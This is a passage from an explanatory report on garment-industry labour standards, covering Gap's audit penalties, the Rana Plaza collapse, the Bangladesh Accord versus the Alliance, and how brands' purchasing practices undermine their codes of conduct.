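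This works only if factories cannot aim for a score just above the line. Managers could hardly have done so, because there were 700 possible violations, repeat offences brought extra deductions, and the workers to be interviewed were chosen at random. Even the auditors did not know the score until they returned to the office and entered their findings. Amengual and Distelhorst checked for a suspicious cluster of factories just above the pass mark and found none.

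Until 2016, Gap took a cooperative approach to factories that failed audits. They received more attention and help with their problems but seldom lost orders. From 2010 to 2014, factories that had narrowly failed did no better at the next audit than those that had narrowly passed. The estimated difference was about one point, and the data make a large benefit from failing very unlikely. The estimated difference for 2015 and early 2016 was also close to zero but less certain.

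Under the scoring system introduced in 2015, 64% of failing factories passed their next audit even before Gap added penalties. But factories near the cut-off apparently improved just as much without a failing grade, perhaps because some had been unlucky on the day of the first audit. Without this comparison, a manager could easily have credited the extra help for the improvement and thought Gap's programme quite successful.

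### What changed when Gap threatened to leave

In mid-2016 new managers at Gap continued to help factories, but the company's buyers also began warning failing factories that they could lose Gap's business if they did not improve. A factory usually got a second chance, but according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*, Gap dropped more than 40% of those that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018.

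A failing grade now raised the next audit score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 20.4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Factories just below the pass mark were no more likely to disappear from the records than those just above it, which suggests that the improvement did not come from Gap dropping the factories least likely to improve.

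Amengual and Distelhorst also worried that Gap's own auditors might have been biased, so they repeated the analysis using only audits by Better Work, whose inspectors arrive unannounced and work independently of the brands. They again found no effect before the penalties and a large effect of about 29 points afterwards, though that estimate rests on only 38 audits.

The Better Work results also help address the objection that some of the improvement could be better forgery, since the study measures improvement by audit scores. A threat to cancel orders gives a factory a reason to treat workers better, but also a stronger reason to forge its records. Unannounced visits make forgery harder, although a factory that always keeps a second set of books would still be ready for them. Gap's auditors recorded the most serious kind of problem with document transparency in only about 5% of audits, far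 below the share that Kuruvilla considered unreliable in China and India. The samples and definitions differ, but Gap's auditors may well have missed some deception.

Serious violations became rarer. Among factories that failed after the change, the average number of violations in the most serious category, which includes obstructed exits and verbal abuse, fell from 0.8 to 0.2 at the next audit. The average for all violations fell only from 21.6 to 16.3. Amengual and Distelhorst suspect that most factories stop improving once they pass because they are no longer under threat.

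The threat was effective mainly with suppliers that had worked with Gap for at least six years, and had almost no effect on newer ones. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), adds that suppliers facing more competition also improved more. Both results make sense, because these factories had more to lose.

Many brands could not make such a strong threat. Gap often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and half its suppliers had worked with it for over six years. In Bangladesh, according to research that Amengual and Distelhorst cite, the average buyer-supplier relationship lasted only two years.

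### Help, training and publicity

Every factory in the Gap study got a correction plan and some technical help, including those that passed, so the study tested only the extra attention that came with a failing grade. It does not show that helping factories is useless. Gap also continued to help factories after it introduced penalties, and the penalties may have worked partly because managers now had a reason to take the advice.

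This makes it easier to reconcile the results with those of Hugill and colleagues, who used data from a large auditing firm to study which suppliers improved over time. Suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained and when the brand took a cooperative approach to monitoring. Each factor also had a larger effect when the other was present, probably because a trained auditor has more to teach and a manager who does not feel under attack is more willing to listen. But brands that cooperate with their suppliers may differ from other brands in many ways, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison at Gap's pass mark.

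Brands can also reward factories that improve, but don't necessarily do so. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, studied another retailer with a strong reputation on labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped some of the worst, but it did not buy more from those that got better.

Publicity can also push factories to improve. Hugill and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when they faced pressure in their own country, for example from local campaigners and a free press. Better Work's programme in Cambodia resumed publishing individual factories' names and violations in 2014, and the economist Raymond Robertson found that compliance then improved. A factory whose violations are public has to worry about all its customers, including those that never sent an auditor. However, most audit results remain secret, so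 workers and rival buyers cannot check them.

Even the more successful programmes may do little for unions. Reviewing earlier research, Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter conclude in *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks* that private regulation can somewhat improve benefits, hours and safety, but not necessarily freedom of association. The Gap study cannot settle this because its audits, like the Fair Labor Association's, were poorly suited to finding violations of union rights.

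## The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories, collapsed in 2013 when its pillars gave way. Social auditors can read payrolls and test fire doors, but they do not normally assess whether a building's pillars can carry its floors.

### The collapse of 24 April 2013

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Savar, near Dhaka, with shops and a bank on the lower floors and five garment factories above them. *Broken Dreams* (2013), an investigation by the Bangladeshi human rights group Odhikar, reports that the municipality approved the building without taking responsibility for the structural design, and that the owner, Sohel Rana, never had the permission he needed from the capital's development authority. He later used his political influence to get approval for more floors. In 2013 he was storing cement and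 bricks on the roof to add another floor.

On 23 April, cracks two inches deep appeared in three pillars. A local engineer called the building vulnerable and said specialists should inspect it immediately. Rana told journalists the cracks were not a hazard and told them not to report the damage. The factories closed for the day, but managers at one of them took the workers' time cards to make sure the workers came back.

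The next morning workers refused to go in, but Rana and the factory owners forced them to. According to AsiaNews' *Rana Plaza collapse victims compelled by employers*, the factories threatened to dock three days' wages for every day missed. The building collapsed at 8.58 a.m. and killed 1,134 people. The bank had told its staff to stay at home, and none of them died.

The garment workers also knew about the cracks, but they could not afford to lose their pay and had no one to refuse the work on their behalf. Human Rights Watch's *Witness* (2015) notes that fewer than 140 of Bangladesh's more than 4,500 garment factories had a union at the time.

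Odhikar listed Primark, Mango and the Canadian retailer Loblaw among the factories' buyers. Benetton at first denied reports that it was also a buyer. The Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had conducted a social audit of at least one of the factories, Phantom Apparels, in June 2012, ten months before the collapse.

In 2016, survivors and campaign groups complained about that audit to the German office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they objected to the auditors' findings on labour rights and the quality of the building's construction. The OECD says mediation failed because the two sides disagreed too deeply about social audits. In its final statement of June 2018, the office recommended further discussion. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory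 audits* (2018) reports that one of the topics recommended was whether factory owners should pay for audits.

TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) said that the statement had ruled out any joint responsibility for the collapse, and that the company had done social audits on one floor of the complex. This may be a good defence for the auditor, but it gives little reassurance about social audits, because a brand could receive a report on a factory even if no engineer had checked whether the building was safe.

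### Why brands signed within three weeks

Brands had several warnings before Rana Plaza. The Worker Rights Consortium's 2014 *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* counts more than 200 deaths in seven fires and building collapses at Bangladeshi garment factories in 2005 and 2006. Another 21 workers died at the Garib & Garib factory in February 2010. A later fire killed 29 at That's It Sportswear, which made clothes for Gap and VF. At a meeting in Bangladesh in early 2011, labour groups asked the brands to accept independent inspections and help factories pay for repairs, but the brands, led by Walmart, refused.

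Labour groups went on negotiating with individual companies. Gap contributed to the text of a memorandum on fire and building safety, but in October 2012 it announced that it would run its own programme instead. The Clean Clothes Campaign complained that this programme had no role for workers and no binding commitments. Parallel talks with PVH, formerly Phillips-Van Heusen, had begun in late 2011. The memorandum was dated March 2012, so the unions already had a text to work from when Rana Plaza collapsed a year later.

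The global union federations IndustriALL and UNI signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh on 15 May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse. About 40 brands joined at the start, and by July 2015 there were 220, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

The size of the disaster mattered. Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman describe it as a "focusing event," which drew so much attention that companies could not carry on as before. Signing together also made the promise less risky, since a brand that paid for safer factories on its own could have lost business to cheaper competitors. The cost of running the programme was also capped at $500,000 a year for each company.

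Walmart, Gap, Target and VF still refused to sign the Accord. American companies had some reason to be nervous about a binding contract, because American courts allow class actions and lawyers there often work for a share of the damages. But other American companies signed, so the legal risk was evidently not prohibitive. The companies that refused set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013.

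### The two agreements compared

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is seven pages long. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* is more than twice as long but commits its members to less.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Brands, two global union federations and Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands and retailers, mostly North American |
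| Role of unions | As many seats as the brands on the steering committee, with an ILO chair | None in the agreement; companies appoint the board |
| Legal force | Binding arbitration, enforceable in the brand's home courts | Members can enforce promises only through the Alliance's own bylaws; outsiders have no rights |
| Who inspects | Staff chosen by an independent safety inspector | Inspectors whom members choose from an approved list |
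| What is published | Each factory's inspection report and repair plan, within six weeks | A monthly list of factories, with problems found and progress on repairs |
| Who pays for repairs | The factory, but brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable | The factory, with loans from members who choose to offer them |
| Duty to keep buying | Two years at similar volumes from the main factories, if commercially viable | None |
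| Right to refuse unsafe work | From the start, without loss of pay | From April 2014, for imminent and serious danger to life |
| Penalty for a brand that breaks its word | An arbitrator's award | Expulsion and loss of fees |

The Alliance's managing director called the Alliance a "gentleman's" agreement. The WRC, an observer on the Accord's steering committee, objected that only Walmart and Gap could hold each other to their promises. Even that was difficult, because Alliance members waived the right to sue one another. The ILO agreed to chair the Accord's committee but turned down the Alliance because it did not include workers' representatives.

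The Alliance bound its members in one respect. Its largest buyers each paid $1 million a year, twice the Accord's maximum, and a member that left within two years owed its contributions for all five. For a large buyer that meant $5 million in total, unless it had stopped buying from Bangladesh. But a company could avoid this penalty by staying in the Alliance and doing very little about its factories. A member had to stop using an unsafe factory only if the member itself judged it unsafe.

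The Accord also limited brands' duties. A brand had to put factories making about 65% of its Bangladeshi output through full inspection and repair. Its other factories got only a limited inspection, unless that revealed a high risk. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brands buying from it had to warn it and eventually stop buying. During repairs, brands had to make sure workers kept their jobs and regular income for up to six months. In March 2014, Accord engineers found the Softex building in danger of collapse and had it evacuated. The owner was at first vague about wages, but after the Accord intervened he paid the workers what they had earned plus another three months' pay.

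Whether brands had to pay for repairs was soon disputed. The Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University wrote in 2014 that the Accord did not require them to. The WRC called this a plain factual error. The Accord's text partly supports the WRC. It required brands to negotiate terms that made repairs financially feasible, but they could do this through prices, loans, government support or other means. It set no amount, so someone had to decide whether a particular brand had done enough.

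### Taking a brand to arbitration

Under the Accord, a union with a complaint against a brand first took it to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties helped to choose, and the arbitrator's decision was final. If the brand did not obey, the union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the decision under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration. The union therefore did not have to rely on Bangladeshi courts or on publicity.

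IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases in 2016, one in July and one in October, each against a global fashion brand. According to *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020), the unions alleged that the brands had not required their suppliers to finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that let the suppliers pay for them. The unions wanted the brands to set aside money for repairs at hundreds of factories and to give the workers danger pay.

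The cases moved slowly, partly because the Accord's arbitration clause was badly drafted, perhaps in a hurry. It did not specify where the arbitration would take place, which country's law applied or who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties could not agree. It referred to a model law that countries use to write their own legislation, rather than to a set of rules for running a case. The parties eventually agreed on rules and on holding the arbitration in The Hague, but not on which law applied. The unions wanted Dutch law and the brands wanted Bangladeshi law.

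The brands also wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret, while the unions wanted to publish almost everything. In September 2017 the three arbitrators accepted that they had the power to hear the claims. They allowed the public to know about the cases but not the brands' names, because the Accord itself published information about factories without naming the brands that used them. This was a reasonable reading of the contract, but it prevented shoppers and students from adding pressure of their own.

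According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, two months before a hearing was due. The terms of the first settlement are confidential. IndustriALL reported that the second brand would pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands met the terms.

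Two million dollars among 150 factories is about $13,000 each, which is unlikely to pay for strengthening a building. The settlements also produced no ruling on how much a brand must contribute. But they made two companies act on promises they had allegedly neglected, and LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the settlements together covered more than 200 factories. That is about an eighth of the roughly 1,600 under the Accord. No earlier code of conduct had given unions a comparable way to make a brand pay.

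The 2018 version of the Accord fixed most of the drafting problems. It named The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and Dutch law.

### What the inspections achieved

Both programmes sent engineers to check factories' structures, wiring and fire safety. By spring 2014 the Accord had inspected 280 factories for fire and electrical hazards and 240 for structural ones, and was inspecting 45 a week. The Alliance claimed 400 inspections, but the WRC pointed out that Walmart had carried out more than 200 of them before the Alliance began work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017) counted 2,256 factories under the two programmes in March 2017, about half the country's garment factories.

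Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that by spring 2018, the Accord's factories had fixed about 84% of the hazards that inspectors found, and the Alliance's had fixed 90%. It also reports that the Accord had cut off 96 factories for failing to make progress, and the Alliance 168.

The Alliance closed in December 2018 with a final repair completion rate of 93%. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) and Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report* record that it had cut off 178 factories by then and that 428 had finished all the main repairs in their original plans. The rate for the repairs most critical to saving lives was 90%. After the Alliance closed, the Clean Clothes Campaign put the Accord's rate at 89%.

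An earlier Accord report, summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, put the overall repair rate at 81%. Only 107 Accord factories had completed all the repairs from their first inspection, though 603 had done at least 90% of them. A factory can spend a long time on its last few repairs, which may well be the expensive ones.

Both programmes also let workers complain confidentially about safety. The Alliance said that more than 1.5 million workers had access to its helpline, but this figure does not measure how many hazards were fixed because of calls.

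### How much the contract mattered

The Accord's published repair rates were slightly lower than the Alliance's. If binding force were the main reason factories became safer, the Accord should have done clearly better.

The rates are not quite comparable, though, because the Alliance dropped a much larger share of its factories. Devex appears to have swapped the programmes' supplier totals, giving about 800 for the Accord and 2,000 for the Alliance, although the Accord was larger. If those totals are switched, the Alliance had dropped about a fifth of its factories by spring 2018 and the Accord about a twentieth. If 80 out of 100 factories have fixed 90% of their hazards and the other 20 have fixed 60%, the average is 84%, but a programme that drops the slow 20 can report 90%. Dropping slow factories could explain the entire difference between the two programmes' rates, but the published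 totals are not detailed enough to check.

The Accord required brands to keep buying from their main suppliers and to make repairs affordable, so it unsurprisingly cut off fewer factories than the Alliance. The Accord was slower, but it may have been better for workers in dangerous buildings, because dropping a factory does not repair it. On the other hand, the threat of losing orders improved scores at Gap's suppliers, and the Alliance evidently made that threat credible.

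The lists also overlapped because some factories sold to members of both programmes, so each programme could report repairs that the other's members had insisted on. Both programmes responded to the same disaster under the same public attention, and both brought many buyers together so that a factory could not easily play one buyer off against another.

A better comparison is with the factories in neither programme, which the Bangladeshi government inspected. It started with 1,549 factories but later reported on only 754, and by February 2018 just 14% of those had fixed more than half of their problems. These factories probably had less money and less demanding customers to begin with, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Organised pressure from buyers seems to have made a big difference, whether or not the buyers had signed a binding contract.

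*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) gives the Accord's binding character much of the credit for the safety gains, while acknowledging delays. The repair rates alone do not establish this. The Alliance is also not a clean test of a voluntary scheme, because it existed only as an alternative to the Accord. Its members had to show universities, reporters and shoppers that they were doing as much as their competitors. *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, 2014) gave workers in Alliance factories a right to refuse dangerous work, almost a year after the Accord had promised a broader one. Before the Accord began in 2013, several of the same companies had run voluntary inspections in Bangladesh for years and achieved very little.

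The two arbitrations are therefore the clearest evidence that the Accord's binding force mattered. Although a contract makes little difference to a brand that already intends to keep its promises, two signatories apparently needed pressure to keep theirs. Some Alliance members may have needed it too, but no union could have taken them to court.

The reforms after Rana Plaza may also have reduced employment and women's wages. Anner found that brands were pressing suppliers for lower prices while expecting them to pay for safer buildings.

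### A trial of safety committees

The Alliance took part in one of the few randomised experiments on how brands enforce labour standards. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh began requiring factories to have safety committees with worker and manager representatives. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) tested the effects of having the Alliance's 29 members enforce this law themselves.

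Boudreau randomly assigned about half of the trial's 84 factories to start the Alliance's six-month committee programme immediately, while the others waited. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike in other ways, so later differences were probably due to the programme. Most other research on factory monitoring has had to rely on natural comparisons, such as between factories on either side of Gap's pass mark.

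Factories in the programme complied better with the law. In *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, an article for VoxDev, Boudreau describes the improvement in safety indicators as small but statistically significant. She found no negative effect on wages, employment or productivity. This is evidence that some safety measures do not reduce employment, although the finding may not extend to measures such as new staircases, which are much more expensive than a committee.

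But factories varied widely around the average. Those with better management improved most, while those with worse management did not improve at all and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Perhaps the programme raised expectations that managers could not meet, or distracted managers who were already struggling. In either case, pressure from buyers was not enough, and these factories probably needed the kind of practical help that Locke and his colleagues had recommended.

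The trial shows that buyers can enforce a law without signing a binding agreement with unions. It did not compare the Alliance with the Accord or test structural repairs, because the waiting factories also belonged to the Alliance and received its ordinary inspections. The Alliance was slow to extend the programme. Its final report recorded working committees in only 181 factories, according to Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*.

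### The court case and the RMG Sustainability Council

The first Accord ran for five years, and in 2018 many of its members signed a second one to finish the repairs and prepare for a handover to Bangladeshi regulators. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* quoted IndustriALL's complaint that brands outside the Accord were getting a free ride. These brands could buy from factories that Accord members had made safe, without contributing to the inspections.

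An order from Bangladesh's High Court nearly forced the handover much too early. It would have stopped the Accord from operating after 30 November 2018. Sheng Lu Fashion's *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019) records that the hearing was postponed until January, while the government's factory inspectorate took over 100 factories from the Accord. Unions had good reason to worry, because the government had secured so few repairs at its own factories.

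Factory owners had reasons to want more control. Under the Accord, they had to finish repairs by a deadline or lose their customers, and they paid for most of the work unless a brand helped. But they had no seats on the steering committee, only a place on an advisory board. The Alliance did have the head of the factory owners' association on its board.

The Accord was still operating in June 2019, but labour groups warned that its independence might be at risk. In 2020 the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over its inspections in Bangladesh. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on the council's board. Under the Accord, unions had shared control with the brands under an ILO chair. The change reduced the unions' share of the votes and gave owners a say in the inspection of their own factories.

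The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* criticises this loss of independence. However, the International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement public version* (2023) leaves the brands' own obligations to a separate steering committee, not to the council. Factory owners do not decide complaints that a brand has neglected its duties, but the committee still depends on the council to find out what is wrong with the buildings.

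### The International Accord and Pakistan

The second Accord was due to end in August 2021, and campaigners had to fight for another binding agreement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021), the International Accord replaced it for 26 months and allowed expansion into other countries. *International Accord Renewed for Record-Breaking 6 Years* (Chua, 2023) reported the next renewal, for three years from November 2023, with an automatic three-year extension due to begin in November 2026.

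Automatic renewal deals with a weakness of the earlier agreements. When a contract expired, the brand was free to leave, and the unions had to pressure it into signing again.

The Accord first expanded to Pakistan, the site of the Ali Enterprises fire. Singsit reported that over 100 brands had signed the renewed Pakistan Accord, which took effect in January 2026 (*Pakistan Accord in 'current form' gets brand backing through 2029*, 2026). It runs until the end of 2026 and then renews automatically until the end of 2029.

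Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they did not intend to sign the renewed Pakistan Accord. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* called this "completely unacceptable." The unions cannot take a brand to arbitration under an agreement it has not signed, so they will have to persuade these four the way campaigners have persuaded brands since 1991.

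## How brands' purchasing practices work against their codes

An ordinary code of conduct puts duties only on the supplier, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which required brands to agree terms that made repairs affordable. The brand remains free to impose prices, deadlines, order changes and payment terms on its suppliers, and these purchasing practices can make the code very hard to follow.

A factory usually deals with two departments of the same brand. The compliance staff want legal wages and a working week of no more than about 60 hours, while the purchasing staff want lower prices and faster delivery, and often change orders after placing them. According to Distelhorst and colleagues, compliance managers often complain that their colleagues in purchasing don't take them seriously. Suppliers complain that price, quality and speed still decide who gets the orders. Nike and other companies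 have admitted that their own last-minute changes and poor forecasts contribute to violations.

### A late order

Suppose a factory has 500 sewers who each make two shirts an hour. In a normal 48-hour week they make 48,000 shirts, so an order for 192,000 takes four weeks. The brand then takes an extra week to approve the sample but keeps the shipping date. To finish in three weeks, everyone would have to work 64 hours a week, which exceeds the 60-hour limit in the brand's code.

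| What the owner can do | Extra cost | Does it break the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Work 64 hours a week | $12,000 in overtime premiums | Yes |
| Work 60 hours and send 12,000 shirts to a workshop that charges 40 cents each | $10,800 | Yes, if the brand has not approved the workshop |
| Hire 167 more sewers, if there are machines for them | $4,000 for every week they are idle afterwards | No |
| Ship late and accept a 5% discount | $48,000 | No |

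Overtime and subcontracting are much cheaper than shipping late, and a late shipment might also lose the factory its next order. Hiring would be cheapest if the factory stayed busy, but paying the new workers through three idle weeks would cost as much as the overtime. Anner (2019), in *Squeezing workers’ rights in global supply chains*, argues that owners who cannot predict their orders therefore keep the workforce small and rely on overtime, which is often forced.

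If the brand had also increased the order by a quarter before the factory bought the fabric, the sewing workers would have needed to work 80 hours a week. The owner would almost certainly have sent some of the shirts to subcontractors, which tend to be smaller workshops with worse conditions that labour and safety inspectors may never visit. Anner thinks unpredictable orders also encourage owners to rent cheap, unsafe buildings, because they can cut workers' hours in a slow month but still have to pay the rent.

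When a brand causes a delay and the factory runs a 64-hour week to catch up, the brand's auditor records the violation against the factory. Factory owners also cause some of these rushes themselves, by accepting more orders than they can handle in case the next month is quiet.

### What suppliers told the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed suppliers about these problems in 2016. *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains*, by Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro, reports the answers of 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries, in farming and many kinds of manufacturing as well as clothing. When demand peaked, 60% of them often or always used overtime, while only 14% often refused orders. Half said that at least 30% of their orders did not allow enough time.

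In textiles and clothing, 52% of suppliers had accepted orders priced below the cost of production during the previous year. Most of them did so to secure future orders, but 46% cited threats from customers. These orders are a minority, and suppliers try to make up the loss on other orders. This is harder for factories with few customers, and about three quarters of the clothing suppliers sold at least 35% of their output to a single buyer.

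The ILO's survey is a poor guide to exactly how common these practices are. The ILO contacted 41,387 suppliers, and only 3.5% replied. Those with a grievance may have been more willing to reply, and any supplier has an obvious reason to blame its customers.

Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro also tested whether these practices were associated with worse conditions, allowing for a supplier's size, industry and country's level of development. Where buyers had imposed prices below cost, hourly wages were about 11% lower. Where suppliers had too little time to fill most orders, working hours were 2.7% longer, or a little over an hour and a half in a 60-hour week. That difference is surprisingly small, given that 59% of suppliers said short deadlines caused overtime. Average hours may hide a few very bad weeks, but short deadlines probably don't explain most of the overtime in factories that work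 60 hours or more all year.

### Bangladeshi prices after Rana Plaza

Anner's team surveyed 223 Bangladeshi garment factories between March 2016 and March 2017. The average price of a garment, before international shipping, fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. The average time allowed to make and ship an order fell from 93 days to 86, and buyers took about 20% longer to pay. Four fifths of the factories said buyers at least sometimes changed the specifications after production had started.

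The average profit margin in 2016 was 7.7%, which Anner describes as a 13.3% decline since 2011, implying an earlier margin of about 8.9%. On these figures, a factory's profit per garment fell from roughly 45 cents to 36 cents, which accounts for about 9 cents of the 39-cent price cut. Costs must have fallen by the other 30 cents, even though the minimum wage had risen by 77%. Cheaper cotton is a likely reason. Cotton prices had more than doubled in the year to February 2011, so the survey's starting date probably makes the price squeeze look worse than it was.

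Trade data for later years are more convincing. Between 2015 and 2017, cotton prices rose by 22%, but the price of Bangladeshi cotton trousers imported into the United States fell by about 10%. In his earlier report on the Accord, Anner put the total fall since Rana Plaza at 13% and calculated that exchange rates explained very little of it. Factories could also have lowered prices without harming anybody by becoming more efficient, but the fall in profit margins suggests that efficiency does not explain the whole cut.

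Anner attributes the buyers' power to changes in trade and retailing. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and Vietnam in 2007, and import quotas ended between those dates, so brands had many more factories to choose from. Mergers and online shopping concentrated sales in fewer large retailers. Gary Gereffi and two colleagues argued in 2005 that suppliers were gaining power as they took over more skilled work, such as buying fabric and interpreting designs. Anner replies that a big buyer can put pressure on fabric prices too.

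The two surveys had similar findings on how buyers responded when governments raised the minimum wage. In the ILO survey, suppliers said that 25% of their customers were willing to pay more to reflect the increase, and only 17% in Bangladesh. In Anner's survey, 13% of factories said that their buyers had raised prices after the 2013 increase, and some of these said the higher price lasted only one production cycle. Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro find this rather paradoxical, because major brands had urged Bangladesh and Cambodia to raise their minimum wages and had promised to pay more if they did.

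In 2017, Anner also surveyed 188 garment workers in their homes. They worked an average of 63 hours a week, and 77% said that overtime was compulsory. Women took home 37 cents an hour and men 44 cents, including overtime and bonuses. The survey did not compare these workers with others whose factories got better prices, so it can't show how much the buyers were to blame for these conditions.

### Falling prices and union rights

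Low prices and short deadlines give factory owners more reason to suppress unions, which might raise costs or interrupt a rushed order. Anner tests this idea with the Labour Rights Indicators, which score countries for violations of union rights on a scale up to 10. In Bangladesh, violations have generally risen since 2000 while the price of trousers has fallen. But two trends in one country can easily coincide without one causing the other.

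Events after Rana Plaza also suggest that prices were not the main influence on union rights. Applications to register unions rose from 12 in 2012 to 392 in 2014, while buyers were still cutting prices. Foreign governments were watching Bangladesh closely, and the Bangladeshi government had made registration a little easier. When foreign attention faded, Bangladesh rejected more applications and repression increased. After wage protests in December 2016, about 1,600 workers lost their jobs and police arrested 34 activists.

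Anner's international comparison is weaker. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of American clothing imports that came from the worst violators among the ten biggest exporters rose from 43% to 71%. But China and Vietnam account for 23 of those 28 percentage points, and both had the worst possible score throughout. China had enormous factories, nearby suppliers of materials and efficient transport, and, as Anner himself points out, it did not compete mainly on low wages.

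### Whether compliance brings more orders

Brands could reduce the conflict by giving more business to factories that treat workers well. In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke looked for this reward in the records of a global sourcing agent, which finds factories for hundreds of retailers and other importers. The agent graded factories from A to D on labour and environmental standards and reported the results to prospective customers. Distelhorst and Locke count A and B as compliant.

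In 2012 compliant factories averaged $4.1 million in orders through the agent, and the others averaged $2.5 million. The compliant factories were also larger, more punctual and better at quality control, so this gap overstates the reward for compliance. Distelhorst and Locke therefore followed 2,447 factories from 2009 to 2012 and measured how orders changed when a factory's compliance status changed. Becoming compliant was associated with a 4% increase in annual orders, or about $110,000 (95% confidence interval 1% to 7%). Clothing was the only industry with a clear effect, perhaps because campaigners had made clothing brands more nervous about their suppliers.

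The agent did not separate prices from quantities, but a factory gains much more from a 4% higher price than from 4% more orders. Suppose it sells $1 million of clothes a year and keeps 2%, or $20,000, as profit. Selling 4% more clothes at the same price would earn it another $800, while selling the same clothes for 4% more would earn it another $40,000, before paying for any improvements. Distelhorst and Locke cite a Fair Wear Foundation estimate that paying a living wage in Chinese and Vietnamese clothing factories would raise importers' prices by 2% to 12%. A 4% price increase could cover that at some factories, but 4% more orders would cover very little of it. Fewer than a quarter of the agent's factories were compliant in 2012, so most owners evidently did not find the reward large enough.

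Amengual and colleagues found no reward for better compliance at a North American sports brand and retailer they call Active. They matched audit records from its factories, about 70 at any one time, with all 6,403 purchase orders it placed between January 2012 and June 2015. When a factory moved from the better half to the worse half for violations, its orders in the next season were $243,000 higher on average. The confidence interval runs from $21,000 to $465,000, and some alternative calculations found no significant effect. None found that factories got more orders when they reduced violations. Changes in price and punctuality did not explain the result.

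One clothing factory had corrected all its known violations by mid-2014. That year it received its smallest seasonal order from Active, worth $1.5 million. In October auditors found that the factory had falsified its records of working hours, and over the next three months Active ordered another $2.3 million of clothes. The factory then corrected almost all its violations again, but Active stopped buying from it because of declining quality and late deliveries.

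Ten of the 13 factories that Active stopped using were in the worse half for violations. At one of these, a manager who was asked to keep records of how he disciplined workers replied, "I will not do this." Active moved much of that factory's work to another that charged the same or slightly more. But before that, it had increased its orders from the first factory for two seasons while violations there got worse.

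Active's compliance staff spent a lot of time persuading factories to improve, and the company sometimes cut off those that refused, but it did not use the size of its orders to reward or punish factories between those two extremes. Amengual and colleagues call this the "missing middle." Interviews with Active's managers suggest that the reasons were mostly practical. Active made most products at only one factory, and moving a product could take months of sampling. Factories also set minimum orders that a medium-sized brand had trouble meeting. Compliance managers did not attend the meetings that allocated orders, and buyers, one of whom called compliance "kind of black and white," tended to assume that any factory still on the list was good enough.

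### Why the two studies disagree

Active's difficulty in moving orders probably explains part of the disagreement. The agent's customers could choose from thousands of factories, while Active often had no other factory ready to make the same jacket. Stable relationships can help workers in other ways; Gap's threats, for instance, worked best on its long-standing suppliers. But a brand that depends on a supplier will find it hard to cut that supplier's orders for a season.

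The studies also measured different things. Distelhorst and Locke measured whether a factory crossed the line between a C and a B, while the main finding about Active concerns the number of violations at factories it had already accepted. Both results would be correct if most buyers treat compliance as pass or fail, because a factory that crosses the line may then gain new customers, while one that goes from twelve violations to five gains none. Distelhorst and Locke also cite Chikako Oka's research in Cambodia, where brands that cared about their reputations rewarded compliant factories with longer relationships.

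Another possible reason is that Distelhorst and Locke compared compliance and orders in the same year, so some factories may have improved because they were expecting more business. This is less likely in the study by Amengual and colleagues, which compared violations with the following season's orders. Some of the agent's 4% may also be business that moved from customers outside its records. The 4% doesn't guarantee the same result for any particular factory.

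### Attempts to change how brands buy

Most proposals for better purchasing have been voluntary. The Fair Labor Association asks buyers to show that their orders correlate with suppliers' labour results. *Addressing barriers to decent work* (Moyo, 2017) announced a free guide to responsible purchasing from the ethical trading initiatives of Denmark, Norway and Britain, whose topics were chosen using the ILO survey. FashionNetwork's *Change the way you do business to tackle labor abuses* quotes Vaughan-Whitehead's complaint that brands "look too much at what is not going well at suppliers" rather than at what they could change themselves.

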